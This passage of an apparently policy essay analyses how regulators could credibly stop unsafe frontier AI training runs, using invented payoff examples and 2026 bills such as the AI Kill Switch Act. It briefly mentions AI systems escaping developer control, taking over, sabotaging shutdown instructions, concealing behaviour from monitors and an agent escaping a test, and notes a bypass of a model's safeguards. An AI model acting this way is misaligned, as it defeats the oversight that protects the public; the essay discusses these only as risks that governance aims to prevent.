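These licences reduce the need for punishment because the regulator sets the terms before anyone enters, though it still has to hold providers to their maximum prices afterwards. The approach also assumes that tests on a limited sample reveal enough about the model. Singh and colleagues tested the approach on fairness and on models that rely on misleading patterns in data, where errors are frequent. Tests on a limited sample might not detect a small chance of a catastrophe.

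### Insurance

Before a lab starts a run, the government could require it to insure against the harm its model might cause. Suppose again that an unsafe run has a 6% chance of causing a disaster costing 100. An insurer that covered the full loss and knew the safeguards were missing would charge at least 6, and the lab would lose 3 on the run. The insurer would have no reason to charge less, because it collects the premium and doesn't bear the loss if the public goes without the model.

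Insurance gives a lab no reason to be careful if every lab pays the same premium, so the insurer has to find out whether the safeguards are there. If it inspects during the run and charges 6 when it finds an unrepairable flaw, the lab will comply as long as it expects the insurer to find such a flaw more than a quarter of the time.

Insurers may also be unwilling to cover a loss of 100. If they limit coverage to 10, the fair premium for an unsafe run is only 0.6, which the lab would rather pay than spend 1.5 on safeguards. Even if the insurer always found the flaw, the limit would have to exceed 25 to deter the lab. The policy must also last until the run ends. If the insurer could cancel it halfway, the regulator would have to decide whether to stop an uninsured run, possibly after the crossover.

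Insurance depends on liability, since a lab that owes nothing after a disaster has little to insure. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei also argues that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

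### Waiting periods

A waiting period bars a lab from using a finished model in certain ways for a fixed time. By then the lab has spent the full 5, so the regulator is even less willing to destroy a flawed model than it was during the run. Forbearance is now worth 3 to the regulator, and a stop order is worth 0. But the regulator doesn't need to issue an order to keep the model out of use during the wait, and afterwards it only has to decide whether to extend the delay.

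Suppose another month of testing loses the public 0.2 and has a 10% chance of revealing a repairable flaw that would otherwise go unnoticed. If repairing the flaw is worth 4, the extra month is worth 0.4 on average, which is more than the 0.2 lost, so the regulator extends the wait. A waiting period can also catch abilities that appeared late in training, because evaluators can study the complete model, but it helps the regulator little with a flaw that nobody can repair.

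Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He assumes, generously, that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. If it applied only to large improvements, a lab could avoid it by dividing one advance into several small ones.

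In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model from Lifland's group to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. A country therefore gives up little by obeying the rule, which makes it easier to enforce, but the rule also delays superintelligence only a little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait as inadequate.

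If researchers use a model before the waiting period ends, the regulator can make them stop, but it can't remove what they have learned. Evaluators therefore need to see how a lab uses its models internally during that period.

### Shutdown plans

With a shutdown plan, the regulator would still make its decision at the same point, but it would lose less by issuing a stop order. Large American banks have to write similar documents, called resolution plans or living wills, explaining how the authorities could wind them up without a public rescue. In its plan, a lab might explain how customers would move to an older model or a competitor, and how it would keep essential services running in the meantime.

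In the invented example, a plan that preserved just over 22% of the model's value would make a stop order credible. Substitutes from rival labs would have the same effect.

A lab that intends to break the rules would therefore want its plan to fail. It could leave out important customers or list substitutes that don't work. So the regulator should test and approve the plan before the run, while refusing a licence is still cheap. A compliant lab has less reason to resist, although it might fear that a good plan would make a mistaken stop order more likely.

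In July, Reps. Ted Lieu (2026), a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed part of this in the AI Kill Switch Act. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow, suspend or shut down models that pose an unacceptable risk. Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have to keep the technical ability to comply. This would make a shutdown quicker and more reliable, but customers would still lose the service unless they had a replacement.

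### Amodei's principles

Several American proposals from the second half of 2026 would give officials power over frontier models, but at very different times.

| Proposal | When officials or courts would decide |
|---|---|
| Amodei's principles, November | At the start of training, before internal use and before release |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October | Once a model poses an imminent risk of great harm |
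| California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, December | Every quarter, for a lab's research as a whole |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | When officials judge a model's risk unacceptable |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Before any advanced development resumes |

The last of these, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules and would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to MeriTalk. Stopping would be the default, so the pause wouldn't depend on an official being willing to interrupt a particular run. But labs couldn't build anything new until Congress agreed on rules, which might take years.

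Amodei thinks a general pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His principles would require a company to assess the risks each time it begins training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the labs. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable, but only through a defined administrative process.

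The assessment at the start of training comes when a refusal would still waste little money. Embedded evaluators could also tell the regulator about a flaw before the crossover. But the government could also use the same blocking power late in a run, when it has much less reason to. If labs expect the government to postpone hard decisions until then, the power will deter them less.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) makes a similar objection to schemes that halt a lab only when auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. Westover compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A company's promise to stop once things become dangerous is also hard to believe, whereas slowing down now shows that the company is serious. Westover prefers fixed limits, such as a six-month wait before labs use new models for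 AI research.

Such schemes also depend on a science of risk assessment that barely exists. Westover expects auditors to disagree and companies to press for approval, so that dangerous work is approved and continues. Regulators might favour some companies, or block a model for so long that an adversary overtakes the United States. Lifland accepts that arguments over these judgements are probably unavoidable, but still thinks the government should have the power, because companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

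Capture is a particular danger when a regulator licenses the same few companies year after year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking it. In the invented example, an unsafe run earns the lab 3 and leaves everyone else with a net loss of 5. A regulator that valued outsiders' money at less than 60% of the lab's would therefore approve the run in advance. At the violation node, even a regulator that valued both equally would let the lab finish. Deciding early thus protects against mild capture but not severe capture. It also doesn't help a safe newcomer if established labs persuade the regulator to refuse it a licence.

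### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating a different proposal in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

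The requirement of imminent harm means the decision would come very late, because a regulator could hardly show that a model was about to cause a disaster before the lab had trained it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and that no other federal body could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

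The court would also have to consider how much a blocking order would hurt the developer, users and the public. These losses are why the regulator in the invented example holds back, so the draft would write the dilemma of a regulator who acts late into law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports an objection by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge who had found an imminent risk would presumably have that harm in mind, but the explicit instruction to consider the harm of blocking favours the lab.

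Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The private regulators in the model by Bova and colleagues had a similar reason to buy poor tests.

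The draft would also override some state laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is today. Hashim thinks its provisions on security and automated AI research are good, but considers it weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. He attributes the weakness partly to how the executive branch treated Anthropic, which gave the company reason to fear arbitrary enforcement.

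Anthropic soon conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In November Amodei went further and wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter in most areas. His principles also cover blocking a training run, but the conditions in the October draft would make it almost impossible to block one in advance.

### California's cap on computing

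On December 7, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would cap the share of computing power that leading labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, rather than require a separate judgment of each model. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that labs would also have to wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

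Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them. The labs would report each month how much computing they use for safety and how much for making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a wider package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans.

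A cap on computing for capabilities research is easier to enforce than a stop order because a lab that exceeds it can move its chips to other work. The public doesn't lose a nearly finished model, and customers may get better service. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They think a year probably isn't enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

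Lifland says Amodei sees less promise in such caps than in blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities. A cap treats careful and careless labs alike, and better algorithms can make up for some of the missing computing power. Labs may also relabel capability research as safety work. Leicht (2026) complains more generally in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what slowing AI would mean in practice, so supporters and opponents argue about different policies.

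The quarterly review would let officials respond to new evidence about risk, but it would also give labs four chances a year to lobby for a higher limit. An official might raise the limit for a lab in the middle of an important project, just as the regulator in the invented example lets a late run finish. Fixing the limit for longer would prevent this, but the state would then be slower to correct a limit that was too strict or too loose.

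The state would also need a penalty for labs that exceed the cap, since it can't take back the research they have done. It could deduct the excess from the lab's next allowance, which would cost the state little to enforce. But if evaluators caught only half of all breaches, the deduction would have to be at least twice the excess, or the lab would still gain computing time on average by cheating.

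## Taking the choice away from the regulator

Some violations will be discovered late, whatever the law requires before a training run. A legislature can prepare for them by changing who decides whether to penalize them, or by fixing that decision in advance. Economists have studied such commitment devices mostly in monetary policy, where governments face a similar temptation to abandon a plan once people have acted on it.

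### Rules and discretion

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a government that picks the best available option at every step can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. Once houses stand there, dams and levees are worth the expense, so the government builds them. People foresee this and build the houses. If they knew the government would never build dams there, they would live somewhere else.

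Each of the government's decisions makes sense given the houses already built. But people decide where to build based on what they expect the government to do later, and a government that reconsiders at each step cannot influence choices they have already made.

The invented run with an unrepairable flaw has the same structure. If the regulator decides what to do only after a violation, it forbears, so labs violate and the public gets −2 over the whole run. If the regulator had to stop every violation it found, a lab that understood this would comply, and the public would get 2.5.

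A few labs might still violate by mistake. Under the rule, half of those runs end in a stop order after the lab has spent 4, and the other half go undetected and are worth −2, for an average of −3. If a is the share of labs that violate anyway, the rule is better for the public as long as

2.5(1 − a) − 3a > −2,

which is true whenever a is below about 82%.

However, the regulator still gains 2 by getting around the rule at the violation node. A commitment device therefore works only if anyone who wants to undo it at that point either can't or would lose at least as much as they gained by doing so.

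### Daily penalties

A statute can make a fine grow every day until the violation ends. This gives the regulator less choice about the fine's size, and the lab pays more if the regulator is slow. But a fine that stops growing when training stops deters less as the run nears its end, because the lab has more to gain from finishing and fewer days of fines left to pay.

Suppose the invented run takes 150 days and the lab spends its 5 at a steady pace. The table shows the smallest daily fine that would make the lab abandon the run, if the lab were certain to pay it.

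| Spent so far (invented example) | Days left | Lab's gain from finishing | Daily fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | $3 billion | $20 million |
| $2 billion | 90 | $5 billion | $56 million |
| $4 billion | 30 | $7 billion | $233 million |

A legislature could avoid this by charging the fine for as long as the lab uses or sells the model.

Several bills in Congress include daily penalties. On September 24, 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Violators would face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that Schatz, Warner and Senator Andy Kim tried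 to force a vote on the bill, which would also require companies to share new models with the government before release. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so the bill permits a large fine without requiring one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, binds companies much more tightly than officials. The Secretary of Homeland Security "shall" write rules that require companies to be able to shut down their models. After an incident, the Secretary "may" order a shutdown but doesn't have to. The Secretary also "may" fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the law, or up to $20 million a day for breaking its rules on emergency orders. The Secretary has to report to Congress after issuing an order but not after deciding against one, which makes leniency easier to hide.

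The bill makes an order from the Secretary fairly hard to escape. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

The fine alone might not make a company obey. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so if an order covered all its models, the company might earn more by ignoring the order and paying a fine of $20 million a day. The Secretary can also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which is a stronger sanction.

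This bill would also do little about unsafe training. It applies after a loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, or unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Leaving out safeguards does not by itself trigger it. The bill covers only companies that offer the technology to others, and it excludes incidents in structured testing, although that exclusion may not apply once an agent has escaped from a test.

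Two other Senate bills would set minimum daily fines. Under one from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a company that withheld required information about an advanced AI system, or deployed the system without complying, "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day". Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. Developers that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

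The last column below applies each daily rate for 165 days, Epoch AI's highest estimate for the length of GPT-4.5's training run.

| Bill | Daily penalty | Minimum? | Amount over 165 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schatz–Warner | Up to $250,000 per violation | No | Up to $41 million per violation |
| Lieu–Moran, general rules | Up to $2 million | No | Up to $330 million |
| Lieu–Moran, emergency orders | Up to $20 million | No | Up to $3.3 billion |
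| Hawley–Blumenthal | At least $1 million | Yes | At least $165 million |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | At least $100,000 | Yes | At least $16.5 million |

A minimum fine is easiest to enforce when the violation is easy to prove, such as a company failing to deliver its model weights on time. But King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that Warner's bill would not require companies to get government approval before releasing a model or to fix the problems that testing found. The bill therefore makes the fine for withholding a model compulsory but sets no penalty for releasing a dangerous one.

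Even a law that says violators "shall be fined" leaves officials a choice, as California's law does, because an official still has to bring the case. After a violation, a reluctant official could decline to bring it and face almost no consequences.

### Orders that follow from a finding

A law could go further and require a stop order whenever an evaluator finds a certain kind of violation. The evaluator would then know that such a finding will destroy the model. An evaluator who cares about total welfare as the regulator does would be just as tempted to let the run finish. Bank supervisors under prompt corrective action could similarly avoid closing a bank by documenting that another course was better.

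The legislature can undo an automatic order too. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to American food law, forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. In 1977, after a study found bladder tumours in rats that ate saccharin, the FDA cited the clause in proposing to ban the sweetener. Saccharin was then the only sugar substitute on the American market. Dieters and diabetics objected, and by November Congress had suspended the ban. It renewed the suspension for years. Scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process that occurs in rats but not in humans.

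Congress took about eight months to block the saccharin ban. A lab with one month of training left couldn't wait that long, so an automatic order to halt training might well stay in force long enough to end the run. An order to withdraw a popular finished model would be easier to overturn, because its customers could lobby for as long as the withdrawal lasted.

The European Union has already revised its own AI commitments. Under the original AI Act, rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment and credit-scoring tools were to apply from August 2, 2026, and rules for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and Mills gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Complaints from European companies about slower product development contributed to the delays. Companies that had put off preparing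 gained from the change, so they have a reason to wait again.

The postponement did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began on schedule, but it shows that a commitment in legislation lasts only as long as a majority supports it. Kydland and Prescott suggested making new economic policy rules take effect only after two years. A similar delay for amendments to an AI law would outlast any training run, but it would also keep a bad rule in force for two years.

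### A stricter enforcer

Another approach is to leave the decision open but give it to someone who will decide differently. Kenneth Rogoff made the classic case for this in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). A government is tempted to create surprise inflation because it briefly raises employment, and workers who expect this ask for higher wages in advance. Rogoff showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. He also showed that the banker shouldn't care about inflation alone, because such a banker would respond badly to economic shocks.

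In the invented example, suppose an enforcer weighs expected harm k times as heavily as the public does. Letting a run with an unrepairable flaw finish is worth 8 − 6k to the enforcer, which is negative when k exceeds about 1.33. Above that threshold, the enforcer will issue the stop order, and a lab that knows this will comply. The enforcer will still order repairs when the flaw is repairable, because repairs remove the harm and preserve the model.

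Rogoff's warning about excessive strictness applies here too. An enforcer with k = 4 would stop any run with an unrepairable flaw whose expected harm exceeded 2. If the flaw were a lab's honest mistake with an expected harm of 3, stopping the run would leave the public worse off by 5. An enforcer just strict enough to deter the worst violations would let that run finish.

Such a person is hard to identify in advance, and the enforcer also has to keep the job. A president who wants the model could dismiss the head of an ordinary agency with few consequences. Fixed terms and limits on dismissal are meant to prevent this. The Federal Trade Commission's governing statute allows a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet in March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members without alleging any of these.

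The Lieu–Moran bill does almost the opposite of what Rogoff recommended. It gives the shutdown decision to a cabinet secretary whom the president can fire at will. That secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, whose agencies are among those with the most to lose from stopping an American lab.

Elected state attorneys general are harder for Washington to remove, and most of their states would lose little from a shutdown. Suppose a state has 12% of the country's people, and so gets 12% of the harm and 12% of the benefits to people outside the lab. Letting the unsafe run finish is worth 0.12 × (1 − 6) = −0.6 to the state. If the state also receives at least 9% of the lab's gain of 7, through taxes or its residents' shares, it gains overall from letting the run finish. An attorney general in a state without a large lab therefore has more reason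 to be strict than one in California, even though California was the first to sue.

Private auditors aren't harmed when the public goes without a model, but they may soften their findings to keep the lab as a customer. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would use licensed private auditors. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that AI safety groups supported the audits, while the trade group NetChoice objected that they could expose trade secrets. If the lab chooses its auditor, it can respond to a strict finding by hiring a more lenient auditor the next year. If a public body assigns auditors and the lab pays a fixed fee, the auditor has much less reason to please the lab. Someone still has to act on the audit report, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI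 Goes Federal* puts the draft's maximum penalty at $1 million per day.

### Several enforcers

When more than one authority can punish a violation, the lab has to worry about whichever is strictest. In the invented example, a lab that expects either forbearance or a stop order complies if it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that detection will lead to a stop order. If several enforcers decide independently, each can be much less likely than that to act and the lab will still comply.

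| Independent enforcers (invented example) | Chance that each must act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 13% |

In practice, enforcers don't decide independently, because they talk to one another and each may wait for another to pay for a lawsuit. Having more enforcers can also lead to more mistakes. If each of five enforcers wrongly stops 2% of safe runs, a safe lab faces almost a 10% chance that at least one of them will stop its run.

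Private lawsuits add many potential enforcers, and a person who sues for damages has no reason to consider what the public would lose if the model disappeared. But a training run may not have harmed anyone yet, and a plaintiff who wants money will usually settle for it. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, from Law360, describes an October 2026 House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Neither idea would help much against a violation discovered before the model has hurt anyone.

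American environmental law offers a model for earlier action. The Clean Water Act lets citizens affected by pollution sue a company that is violating its permit, and any civil penalties go to the Treasury. However, citizens can't sue if the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the same violation in court. Under a similar AI law, a regulator that wanted to protect a lab could bring a mild case of its own, which might block the citizens' suit for little more than the regulator's legal fees.

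### What federal pre-emption would remove

Congress can remove state enforcers through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The draft Great American AI Act contains a narrower, three-year provision aimed at state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Mills adds that states could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. The draft would therefore remove state powers at the stage when a regulator could still stop a training run.

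The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would be the most exposed. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might survive, because it relies on general laws about business practices and public nuisance. The effect on deterrence could be large if states gained stronger powers. Suppose a future law let a federal agency and three states each seek a stop order, and the lab thought each had a 15% chance of obtaining one. The chance of at least one order would be 48%, enough to deter the lab. With the federal agency alone, it would be 15%.

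Companies do have a reasonable complaint about conflicting rules. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and that a federal framework should replace it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in September to set a strong federal minimum and let states add to it. According to Stan, the Senate draft under negotiation that month would override state AI laws.

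The two sides disagree mainly about how many sets of rules there should be. A single set of rules can still have many enforcers. Federal law on children's online privacy, for example, lets state attorneys general sue under the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, has a similar provision. According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026), the U.S. attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This arrangement would address much of the complaint about a patchwork of rules, and a lab would gain less from federal leniency because states could still sue.

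The federal government can also put pressure on states without pre-empting their laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that threatened states' federal funding over their AI laws. A governor or legislature that depended on the money might ask an attorney general to drop a case, even though the federal government could not order the attorney general to do so. Senator Schatz and other senators later introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to a press release from his office.

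### Triggers in chips and data centres

A technical trigger would stop a run without waiting for an official to act. Some of the necessary parts exist. Many modern chips won't run control software that the manufacturer hasn't signed, and Nvidia's H100 can produce signed evidence of its configuration for a remote computer to check. Cloud companies can suspend a customer's account. In December 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it had built optional software to help data-centre operators locate their chips.

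AI chips that slow down or stop unless a regulator renews their licence are still a proposal. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a Center for a New American Security report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, suggested building them, partly to enforce export rules. Each chip would need a new, digitally signed licence after a certain time or amount of computing.

Such a chip can count operations, but it can't detect whether a lab has left out a safeguard, so someone still has to judge the run and decide whether to renew the licence. Whoever holds the signing key can undo the trigger in seconds and loses nothing by doing so. A regulator that would not punish a violation would also renew the licence after one.

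Dividing the key could make it harder to back down from a threatened penalty. If renewal needed signatures from three bodies, and one of them cared little about the lab's profits, that body could refuse to sign. But it might also block a harmless run, or demand something unrelated in return for its signature. A thief who stole the key could keep an unsafe run going, and an enemy might exploit a weakness in the lock to disable chips that hospitals depend on.

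The chips could be more useful for enforcing staged approval. If the licence expires before the crossover, while the regulator still wants to stop an unsafe run, the lock enforces a refusal even against a lab that owns its data centre. The lock would not affect the many chips already in use unless their makers could add it through a software update.

### Settling after a violation

Even a rule that nobody can repeal may allow the regulator and the lab to make a deal. Suppose a violation automatically triggers a stop order unless the two agree on something else. When the flaw can't be repaired, the lab gains 7 by finishing the model and everyone else loses 5. Any payment from the lab between 5 and 7 therefore leaves both sides better off than a stop order.

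Such a deal can still deter violations. If the lab expects to pay 5 whenever the regulator catches it, a violation earns it 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average, compared with 1.5 for complying. The lab finishes the run, and the payment covers the expected harm to other people. But a regulator that values the lab's money as much as anyone else's has no reason to insist on 5, because it gains 2 from the finished model even if the lab pays nothing. If the lab expects to pay less than 3, it does better by violating. A law that allows settlements would therefore need to set a minimum payment or have a judge who is willing to reject settlements that are too low.

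Settlements can also weaken a regulator's reason to investigate. Luigi Franzoni's *Negotiated Enforcement and Credible Deterrence* (1999) analyzes an enforcer that can offer a lighter penalty to suspects who admit guilt but can't commit in advance to investigating those who refuse. Settling saves the expense of investigating. But if most guilty suspects settle, those who refuse are mostly innocent, so the enforcer has little reason to investigate them. Guilty suspects then have less reason to settle.

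The inspection game from earlier, in which the regulator inspects only if at least one lab in ten is in violation, shows how this could work for labs. Suppose labs can settle before an inspection by admitting a violation and making repairs, on terms that leave a guilty lab indifferent between settling and risking an inspection. If half the guilty labs settle, the regulator will still inspect only if at least one in ten of the remaining labs is guilty. That requires about 18% of all labs to be in violation, compared with 10% when nobody can settle.

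The public's average payoff falls only slightly in this example, from 2.05 to about 2.045, because the labs that settle repair their models and the regulator pays for fewer inspections. Settlement is much more dangerous when nobody can repair the flaw, since the additional violations then cause more harm.

### Mistaken findings

The best argument for discretion is that regulators make mistakes. A regulator with a choice can let a run finish if it doubts the evidence, whereas under a binding rule it would have to destroy a safe model because of a faulty test.

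Suppose the law requires a stop order whenever a model fails an evaluation late in the run. Unsafe runs fail half the time, and safe runs fail by mistake with probability e. A safe run that finishes is worth 2.5 to the public. If the regulator stops it after the lab has spent 4 on training and 1.5 on safeguards, it is worth −5.5. The average value of a safe run under the rule is therefore

2.5 − 8e.

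A safe lab's own profit averages 1.5 − 7e, so when e is above about 21%, labs stop starting runs at all.

If every lab would violate without the rule, the public is better off with the rule despite its mistakes, because no runs are better than unsafe ones. But some labs may comply even without the rule, out of habit or concern for their reputation. The rule then punishes labs that needed no deterrence. The next table shows when mistakes make the rule worse for the public than always forbearing.

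| Labs that would comply anyway (invented example) | Rule is worse than forbearance if it stops more than |
|---|---|
| None | Never worse |
| 50% | 21% of safe runs |
| 80% | 11% of safe runs |
| 90% | 6% of safe runs |
| 95% | 3% of safe runs |

Nobody knows the error rate for tests of catastrophic risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, warns that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist". A binding stop order is much easier to defend if it is based on a simple fact, such as training without a licence, than on a judgement that a model is dangerous.

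Requiring a second test would mean fewer safe runs are stopped by mistake, but also fewer unsafe runs are caught. Suppose one test wrongly fails 20% of safe runs. If the regulator may stop a run only after two independent failures, it stops only 4% of safe runs but catches 25% of unsafe ones instead of 50%. The lab then earns 1.25 on average by violating and 1.22 by complying, so it violates.

Discretion also lets officials reverse their decisions quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls later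 that month. It could not have done so under a statute that required a permanent withdrawal.

The same episode shows why critics dislike discretion. In August a group of senators complained of "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect", according to Senator Warner's office (2026). They warned that inconsistent policy could push customers towards foreign models, including Chinese ones. An unpredictable regulator may frighten labs, but it gives them little guidance about which safeguards would satisfy it.

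Making a stop order reversible would limit the damage from mistakes without leaving the initial decision to an official's judgement. The Lieu–Moran bill requires a company to preserve the weights of any model it shuts down. If an appeal could restore a safe model after a delay that reduced the public's payoff by only 0.5, the binding rule would be better than forbearance at any error rate, even when 80% of labs would comply anyway. But saved weights also let officials revive an unsafe model. They would gain 2 by doing so at the violation node, and a lab that expected them to revive its model would have little to fear from the order.
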